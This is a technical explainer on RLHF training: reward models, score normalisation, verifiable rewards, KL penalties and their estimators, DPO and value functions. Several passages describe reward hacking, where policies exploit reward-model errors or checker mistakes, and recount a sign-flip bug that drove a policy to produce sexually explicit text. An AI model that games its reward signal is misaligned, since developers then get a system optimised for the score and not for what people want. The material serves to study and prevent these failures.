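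Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only had supervised fine-tuning, which is a better measure of the effect of reinforcement learning. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

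| | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Robots and Atari games | Continuing and summarising text | Summarising Reddit posts | Following instructions |
| Human judgement | Better of two clips | Best of four texts | Better of two summaries | Ranking of four to nine answers |
| Amount | 700 or 5,500 comparisons | 5,000 to 60,000 judgements | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
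| When people judged | Throughout the run | Before or throughout the run | In batches between runs | Mostly before the run |
| Reward | At every step | Once per text | Once per summary | Once per answer |
| Scores adjusted to | Mean 0, fixed spread | Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 0 for human-written summaries | Mean 0 for human-written answers |

These systems are no longer current. Recipes from 2025 and 2026 still use learned rewards, but combine them with the checkers described under "Programs that check answers".

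### What a learned reward changes

A learned reward is an estimate. Let r be the score that careful judges would give a completion, r̂ the reward model's score, and e the difference between them, so that r̂ = r + e. The expected update then has two parts:

E[r̂ × ∇log π] = E[r × ∇log π] + E[e × ∇log π]

The first part is the update that people want. The second moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. If the error is the same for every completion of a prompt, the second part is zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution is. Otherwise, the policy learns any pattern in the errors. Errors without a pattern mainly add noise, because their effects on the shared weights mostly cancel over many samples.

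Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training on these scores therefore rewards a policy for writing longer summaries than people want.

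Reward models are also most reliable on text that resembles their training data. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation system with openly available models. The training comparisons covered 47 pairings of text sources, and the validation comparisons covered 241. On the validation set, their largest reward model agreed with people 69% of the time. The smallest model's agreement ranged from 51%, barely better than chance, to 77%, depending on the batch of labels. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because the policy's completions gradually move away from the text the reward model was trained on. This is one reason all three language systems penalise distance from the original model.

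The reward model's scores are the update's only information about what people want. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts. The developers were asleep and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

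The move to language also gave up rewards at every step. Stiennon and colleagues score only complete summaries and set γ to 1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Christiano and colleagues, whose agents received a reward at every step, used 0.995 for robots and 0.99 for Atari. (In the InstructGPT paper, γ has a different meaning. It is the weight of an extra term that keeps training the model on ordinary text.)

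Labelling is more efficient when the policy starts out competent. Christiano and colleagues used a quarter of their robotics comparisons on clips of an untrained policy, whereas a language model's first completions are already worth comparing. But training can also weaken abilities that a competent policy already has. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues added the extra term to reduce the damage.

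### Putting scores on a common scale

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so equally accurate reward models can have average scores that differ by several points. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models four times, changing only the random seed. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 percentage points for accuracy and 2.4 points for the average score.

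A good baseline removes this level from the update. At the start of a run, however, the value function may not have learned the level yet. If scores average 40 and the value function predicts 0, every completion looks much better than expected, and the update reinforces all of them. The level also matters whenever the code adds a score from outside the reward model, such as a fixed penalty. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. therefore subtract a constant from the reward model's scores so that human-written answers average zero.

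The spread of the scores also matters. Doubling every score doubles the gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Huang and colleagues use, largely cancel this effect because they divide each step by the typical size of recent gradients. But doubling the scores also halves the relative weight of the penalty for drift, and the optimiser can't correct that. Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.05 for Atari to reuse settings that worked with the games' real rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the mean and variance of the scores on the original model's completions to keep successive versions of their reward model consistent.

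The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not necessarily how much better it is. The reward model can therefore learn a larger gap for a spelling mistake that nearly everyone rejects than for a serious factual error that many annotators overlook.

Some code also rescales the rewards within each batch, a step called whitening. The version that Huang and colleagues tested divides each reward's distance from the batch average by the standard deviation, then adds the average back. For example, rewards of 6 and 2 have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so they become 5 and 3. In their experiments, whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower preference rate.

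None of these adjustments makes scores comparable between prompts. Only a baseline that depends on the prompt can do that.

### Completions that were cut off

The reward model in this design outputs a number at every token, but its training adjusts only the number at the end token. A completion that reaches the length limit has no end token, so its score has no clear meaning. For one short summary, Huang and colleagues report 0.65 at the end token and values from −7.04 to 0.24 at the earlier tokens shown. The values at earlier tokens aren't valid scores, and they are almost always negative in all their reward models.

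The early systems gave a fixed score to completions that had no stopping point where one was required. Ziegler and colleagues assigned −1 to summaries with no line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, and did the same for continuations without a full stop in the right place. Huang and colleagues assigned −1 to summaries with no end token within the 53-token limit. This also teaches the policy to finish in time.

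Whether a fixed score of −1 penalises cut-off completions depends on the scores of finished ones. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives −3.4 to a complete summary by a supervised model, so the summary would have scored better if it had been cut off. If finished completions averaged 40, −1 would be an enormous penalty, and avoiding the length limit would dominate the update. A fixed score therefore makes sense only after normalisation.

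Many programs use the end token as filler to make all texts in a batch equally long, which can cause the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning ignores filler, so it ignores the real end tokens too. The model never learns to produce them and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues use a separate filler token for this reason.

### Retraining the reward model during the run

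One way to keep the reward model reliable is to retrain it on new judgements of the current policy's output. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the real reward. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches for language. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's texts. In the online version, they kept judging new texts as the policy changed. Before the policy generated completion number n, out of 2 million, the system needed this many labels:

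l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

The developers collected some labels before the run and the rest during it. Of the labels collected during the run, 44% had to be in a quarter of the way through, and 75% by halfway. Early labels are more useful because they affect more of the run. If labels arrived late, training paused. After initially training the reward model, the developers retrained it 19 times at evenly spaced label counts, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels so far.

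For Reddit summaries, people preferred the policy trained online to the one trained offline. The preference rate is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. For news articles, the rate was 65%. In the style tasks, the online and offline versions were about equal. The evidence for summaries is fairly weak, because human evaluation was too expensive to repeat over many training runs, and runs differed considerably. In the same results table, for example, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

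Ziegler and colleagues decided against online collection for future work because labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all had to run together, so a bug in one stopped the others. Quality control also identified careless labellers only after some of their answers had been used to train the reward model. They recommended working in batches by collecting judgements, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting judgements on the new policy's texts. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, although most of their comparisons used texts from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised.

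Retraining the reward model also means that the same completion can receive a different score after each round. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because these had worked well with changing rewards.

### Programs that check answers

Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can score the output instead, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running generated code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on these scores. The update rule is the same whether r comes from a program or a reward model.

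*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and is harder to exploit than a learned approximation. Developers can also work out exactly what it rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only such checks. Every prompt had a clear correct answer, so the developers avoided using a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the gradient.

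Programs can also assign the wrong reward, as when tests miss a bug or a checker rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. By the reasoning above, this robustness should depend on the kind of error, since a policy can learn a checker's consistent mistakes just as it can learn a reward model's.

Many requests have no checkable answer. Lambert's *Lecture 5* uses the prompt "Explain opportunity cost in economics", where scoring requires judging clarity, accuracy and completeness. One option is a rubric, a list of separate criteria that allows partial credit. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares graded rubric scores with pass-or-fail scores, using eight completions per prompt. If all eight fail, they receive the same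 pass-or-fail reward, and a method that compares them has nothing to learn from. Graded scores make such ties less common.

Developers can also add several rewards together, but their scales have to match. The scores of the largest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.9. If a developer added such a score to a check worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer whose style put it one standard deviation above average would beat a correct answer of average style, by 1.9 to 1. Developers can set this trade-off deliberately by normalising each reward and choosing explicit weights. Christiano and colleagues similarly normalised each of their three reward predictors before averaging them.

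Another solution is to use different rewards for different prompts. In Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, followed by a small reinforcement learning stage with checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, used checkable rewards in its main stage. Its final stage used checks for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. Among 2026 recipes, Kimi K3 merges nine specialised models into one, and GLM-5 runs three stages of reinforcement learning before merging its specialised models.

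### Is RLHF really reinforcement learning?

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo learned from games, with winning as the reward, and surpassed the best human players. To train it by RLHF instead, developers would show people pairs of board positions, collect perhaps 100,000 opinions on which looked better, train a model to predict those opinions, and reward the program for reaching positions that the model scored highly.

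Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. First, the reward is only a "vibe check", because a position that looks good isn't necessarily a winning one. Second, and more seriously, the program would soon find strange positions that score highly by accident, because the reward model has seen nothing like them. Karpathy writes that, for the same reason, developers have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, before the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

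The algorithm in RLHF is reinforcement learning, so "barely RL" is wrong as a description of it. Williams's proof holds for any number that evaluates the output, including one from another network. Christiano and colleagues write that once the predictor has supplied the rewards, they have "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". Lambert considers the implementation of RLHF very distinct from traditional reinforcement learning. RLHF is a narrow case because the completion usually doesn't affect the next prompt, but reinforcement learning has always included one-step problems like this.

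Karpathy's objection is stronger on his main concern, the quality of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising too hard against their reward model eventually made summaries worse, which supports his second reason. How well his first reason holds depends on the task. Whether someone has won a game of Go doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but readers' considered preferences are much of what a developer wants from a poem or a summary, so a model of those preferences is closer to the real goal. The robotics results also show that a learned reward can work nearly as well as the real one, though those tasks were easy for people to judge and the predictor received new comparisons throughout training.

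Karpathy accepts that RLHF is useful, mainly because choosing the best of several poems is easier than writing a good one. The summarisation results fit this explanation, because people preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written ones the models had first learned to imitate. Lambert responds to the related criticism that RLHF is "just style transfer" by arguing that style is central to the method's value and improves a model's abilities as well as the experience of using it.

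Karpathy also wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at production scale. But the following month OpenAI released o1, which was trained on verifiable rewards, and nearly every other major developer followed, according to the programmer Simon Willison's review of 2025 (Willison, 2025). In December 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy called this kind of training, which covers problems such as mathematics and code, the "de facto new major stage". He had also asked how anyone could objectively score a joke or the summary of an article, and developers still rely largely on learned rewards for open-ended requests like these.

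## Keeping the model close to its starting point

A policy that pursues only the reward model's score drifts away from the text on which that score is reliable, so RLHF charges the policy for moving. The quantity to maximise becomes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets the price of one nat of divergence in points of reward. At β = 0.1, moving 10 nats away pays off only if it raises the average reward by more than one point.

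Ziegler and colleagues apply the penalty to each completion separately, by replacing the reward model's score with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ is the reference model. Suppose a completion scores 2 and has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference model. The log ratio is 6, so with β = 0.05 the completion's reward is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. A completion that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model has a negative log ratio, which raises its reward. The average log ratio over completions from the policy equals the KL divergence, so maximising the average of R maximises J. The log ratio of a completion is also the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty to each token separately and add the reward model's score at the last one.

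### Origin and purposes

Training a sequence model this way predates RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody, but its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but they don't capture everything that makes a melody pleasant, and reinforcement learning tends to overwrite what a network has learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and maximised the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the copy. The constant does the same job as β. They took the approach from KL control, a branch of control theory, and trained the network with variants of Q-learning. People rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The same method raised the share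 of valid molecules produced by a second network, which wrote chemical formulas.

Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted the penalty for RLHF, name three purposes for it. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. In their two style tasks, it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

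The entropy bonus comes from splitting the divergence in two, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) × log π_ref(y|x)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many completions. The second term is high when the reference model also assigns high probability to the policy's completions. Ziegler and colleagues print samples that show what each term contributes. With a sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty, two samples from one prompt were the same string of gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the entropy bonus but not the second term, the two samples differed but were still gibberish.

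### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, and leaving out (y|x) for brevity, the steps are

J(π) = Σ π × r − β × Σ π × log(π / π_ref)
= −β × Σ π × [log(π / π_ref) − r/β]
= −β × Σ π × log(π / (π_ref × e^(r/β)))

The expression π_ref × e^(r/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives

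π* = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and points out that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating complicated distributions.

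Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. With β = 0.5, the factor e^(r/β) is 1 for the first answer and e² = 7.39 for the second. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.9 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 1.639. The second answer's new probability is therefore 0.739/1.639 = 0.45.

| β | Second answer's probability under π* | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
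|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy has an objective value of 0.451 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.25. Staying at the reference model would give 0.10, and always choosing the second answer would give 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15.

Under this formula, the odds of one answer against another are their odds under the reference model, multiplied by e to the power of (difference in reward)/β. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change these odds, which is appropriate because pairwise comparisons can't determine that constant. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

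*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto a few answers, because every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.1, the first answer keeps a probability of 0.0004, so a user would almost never see it.

Training may also end well before the policy reaches π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment classifier by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still clearly below the optimum for the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

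Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, rearranges the formula for the optimal policy π* to give the reward, r = β × log(π*/π_ref) + β × log Z. DPO then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the unknown Z cancels because both answers share a prompt. This lets the policy learn directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a loop of sampling and scoring.

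### A Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a starting belief about which text to produce. The factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. Training the policy then amounts to approximating a known target distribution.

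Korbak and colleagues argue that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completion, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had tried every possible text, so they treat it as a flaw in the objective rather than in the reward or the exploration. People want a language model to produce a variety of good texts, but variety doesn't raise expected reward. They add that a related method, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

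Korbak and colleagues' reading is mathematically correct, but it describes the same objective and the same updates in different terms. In practice, it helps distinguish runs that fail because the target distribution is wrong from runs that fail because training doesn't reach it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments at Anthropic, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

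The Bayesian reading also fits least well when it comes to the choice of β. With Bradley–Terry scores, e to the power of the score difference is the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. At β = 1, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds by these preference odds. At β = 0.02, it would first raise the preference odds to the 50th power, as if 50 people had independently made the same judgement. If 73% of people prefer one answer to another, a lead of one point, the preferred answer's odds are then multiplied by about 5 × 10²¹. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence. By that standard, typical RLHF settings correspond to an extreme update, and the limited length of the run does much to keep the model near its starting point.

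### Choosing β

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Response length matters too, because the divergence accumulates over tokens. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 50-token summary and 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In other experiments they found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. They therefore chose a target divergence and let the software adjust β during the run:

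e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)
β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The clip function limits the error e to between −0.2 and 0.2 so that one noisy measurement can't change β sharply. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after 35 adjustments. When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy can move further from the reference model.

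The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, in continuations of 24 tokens. If a policy keeps only a fraction f of the reference model's probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining continuations unchanged, its divergence from the reference model is log(1/f). So 6 nats corresponds to keeping the best 1 in 400 continuations, and 10 nats to the best 1 in 22,000.

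With the controller, someone still has to pick a target instead of a coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues instead tried a range of fixed coefficients for InstructGPT. Values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and the results were poor both with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2.

Those values may not suit other systems. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) found that the best β depends on the reward model. Part of the reason is that reward models score on different scales. Reliability should matter too, because a reward model that stays accurate on unfamiliar text lets the policy move further before the scores become misleading. A developer who replaces the reward model should therefore tune β again, even if the new scores have the same spread.

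### Estimating the divergence from samples

Averaging log ratios isn't the only way to estimate the divergence from samples. Let d be the log ratio for a sampled token, that is, its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

- k1 = d
- k2 = d²/2
- k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d

The first estimator is the log ratio d, which is right on average but noisy and often negative. The second is less noisy and never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds e^(−d) − 1 to the first. This added term averages to zero over samples from the policy, because e^(−d) is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, and that ratio averages to 1. The third estimator is therefore right on average, and it is also never negative.

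The table applies them to the earlier yes/no example, in which training raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 and the true divergence was 0.368. It also includes a case in which the probability has risen only to 0.6 and the divergence is 0.020.

| Estimator | Average, "yes" at 0.6 | Standard deviation | Average, "yes" at 0.9 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
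| k2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1. This advantage disappears as the policy moves further away, because a token that has become rare under the policy makes e^(−d) very large.

Another way to reduce the noise is to average over every possible next token at each position, instead of relying on the one that was sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes this method, which uses probabilities the network already computes.

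All this assumes that the samples come from the policy being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction on tokens from any other source. This matters when a run reuses completions from an earlier version of the policy.

### In the reward or in the loss

A program can apply the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that the software minimises. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward, so, like the score, it affects the weights as a plain number that multiplies ∇log π. The alternative is to add β times an estimator to the loss and compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. GRPO, a 2024 method that needs no value function and is now very common, made the second approach popular, usually with k3 as the estimator.

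The two approaches look equivalent, but they aren't. The divergence depends on the weights in two ways, because they determine both the log ratio of each completion and how often each completion occurs. Its gradient therefore has two parts, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇log π]

Here k is an estimator that is right on average, such as k1 or k3. Putting k in the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation doesn't account for how the random draw depends on the model's parameters. Putting k in the reward gives only the second part.

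For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. The second part is therefore the whole gradient. So putting k1 in the reward is correct, but putting it in the loss only adds noise without restraining the model.

When k3 is in the loss, its gradient is (1 − e^(−d)) × ∇log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. This still pulls the policy back, but towards a different compromise between reward and closeness. When k3 is in the reward, the average gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of the swapped divergence. The two nearly cancel when the models are close. When the models are further apart, the swapped term can outweigh the correct one and push the policy away from the reference model.

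In the yes/no example, suppose the only weight is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". If the penalty's gradient is positive, the penalty lowers the probability of "yes" back towards 0.5.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient, "yes" at 0.6 | Average gradient, "yes" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.097 | 0.198 |
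| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 |

k2, the estimator with the wrong average, has the right gradient when used in the loss, because the derivative of d²/2 is d × ∇log π. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimators in the loss. But for completions of many tokens, k2 gives only part of the gradient when the code applies it token by token. Each token also affects how far the policy will diverge at later positions, and Tang and Munos show that token-level losses omit this effect. Subtracting k1 from the reward includes it, provided each token's credit includes the penalties that follow it.

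Swapping the divergence also changes the optimum, which Tang and Munos give as β × π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the swap raises the second answer's optimal probability from 0.45 to 0.59 at β = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.9996 to 0.91 at β = 0.1. The swapped divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for an answer that is likely under the reference model approaches 0, so it keeps more probability on such answers when β is low.

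In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. Training was stable with the other two combinations, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

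Tang and Munos found less of a difference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problem, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced about the same reward at each level of divergence. They suggest that the order of the two distributions matters little while the models are close. In a second experiment, the only goal was to bring an 8-billion-parameter model closer to a 70-billion-parameter model. These two models started far apart, and the k3 loss made little progress while the correct gradients worked.

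Results also differ between types of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studied models that don't write strictly from left to right and found that training was stable only with k2. With k1, the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew out of control, as expected from a penalty that doesn't restrain the model.

Subtracting k1 from the reward is the safest default, because it gives a correct gradient when the completions come from the current policy and it did best in the most direct comparison. Classic RLHF systems such as InstructGPT work this way. When the completions come from an older version of the policy, no combination in Shah and colleagues' study has a correct gradient. The evidence on how much the choice matters comes almost entirely from mathematics problems.

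### Dropping the penalty

Many recent systems that train on checkable answers use no penalty. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* gives DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, as an example. Without the penalty, the run doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory or pass every completion through it. One of the original reasons for the penalty also no longer applies, because a program that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't become less accurate as the policy's style changes. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, lower values of β gave higher scores.

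The penalty can also hold back learning where the model most needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight. Nearly all the difficulty was at a few tokens where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens kept falling back to its original level. Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty, despite their title, but multiplied it at each token by a measure of the original model's confidence. This left the policy freer where the original model had been unsure, and it learned much better. They tested only one task, on a model with just 85 million parameters, and the method wouldn't help where the original model is confidently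 wrong.

The main worry about removing the penalty is that the policy will forget other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting even without a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed performance on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it considerably.

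The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. For language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the weights themselves predicted forgetting much less well. (This is the divergence with the original model first, the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. In the image experiment, the usual order did almost as well, at 93%.)

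Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small drift to on-policy data. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the two correct answers in the same proportions, at 75% and 25%, and diverges from the original by 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that use only the rarer correct answer also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is 2.30 nats. Two further experiments support this explanation. On the science questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers drifted about as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained on both good and bad answers from other models drifted about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than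 reinforcement learning.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully correct policy closest to the original. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this. For a softmax policy, the average change in an answer's logit is proportional to the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the three-answer example above, the logit of the 30% answer therefore rises three times as fast as that of the 10% answer, so their proportions don't stay fixed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards fewer outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability.

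The result doesn't carry over to learned rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, as β approaches zero, the formula for π* keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions. With a reward model, two answers almost never have exactly the same score. If the two correct answers scored 1.2 and 1.3, the optimum without a penalty would put all the probability on the second, even if the difference were only an error in the reward model. This agrees with experiments on learned rewards, in which Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish without the penalty and InstructGPT did poorly without it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only success-or-failure rewards and models of moderate size.

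Even with checkable answers, the penalty can help when the samples are out of date. Large runs often generate completions with a policy several updates old to avoid leaving hardware idle. When Shah and colleagues tested this, some runs without a penalty became unstable, and a β of only 0.005 steadied them, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They also mention the compromise of replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy at regular intervals, so that the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go.

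Other parts of the loop also limit drift. Developers can stop a run once the divergence reaches a chosen limit, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that using an explicit penalty instead often makes little difference. PPO separately limits how much each update can change the policy (see "Limiting the size of each update"). The section "Telling real improvement from a higher score" discusses whether the penalty keeps a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

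## Working out which answers did better than expected

Each completion's total reward, R, combines the reward model's score with the KL penalty. To turn R into an advantage, the software has to estimate the reward that the policy can expect on that prompt. PPO makes this estimate with a value function, and errors in the function's predictions can make the policy updates worse. RLOO and GRPO instead compare several completions of the same prompt, which takes more sampling and gives every token in a completion the same advantage.

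### Training a value function

The value function has an extra layer that outputs its prediction, V(sₜ), at every token, where sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before position t. If the code applies the KL penalty at each token, the prediction has to include the remaining penalties as well as the final score. Training compares each prediction with the reward the completion received from that point on, then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference.

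The software computes the advantages before it updates the value function. In the extreme case, a value function updated first would fit the new batch perfectly, its errors on that batch would all be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*).

The advantages come from the temporal differences described under "Actor-critic methods". With γ = 1, the difference at token t is

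δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

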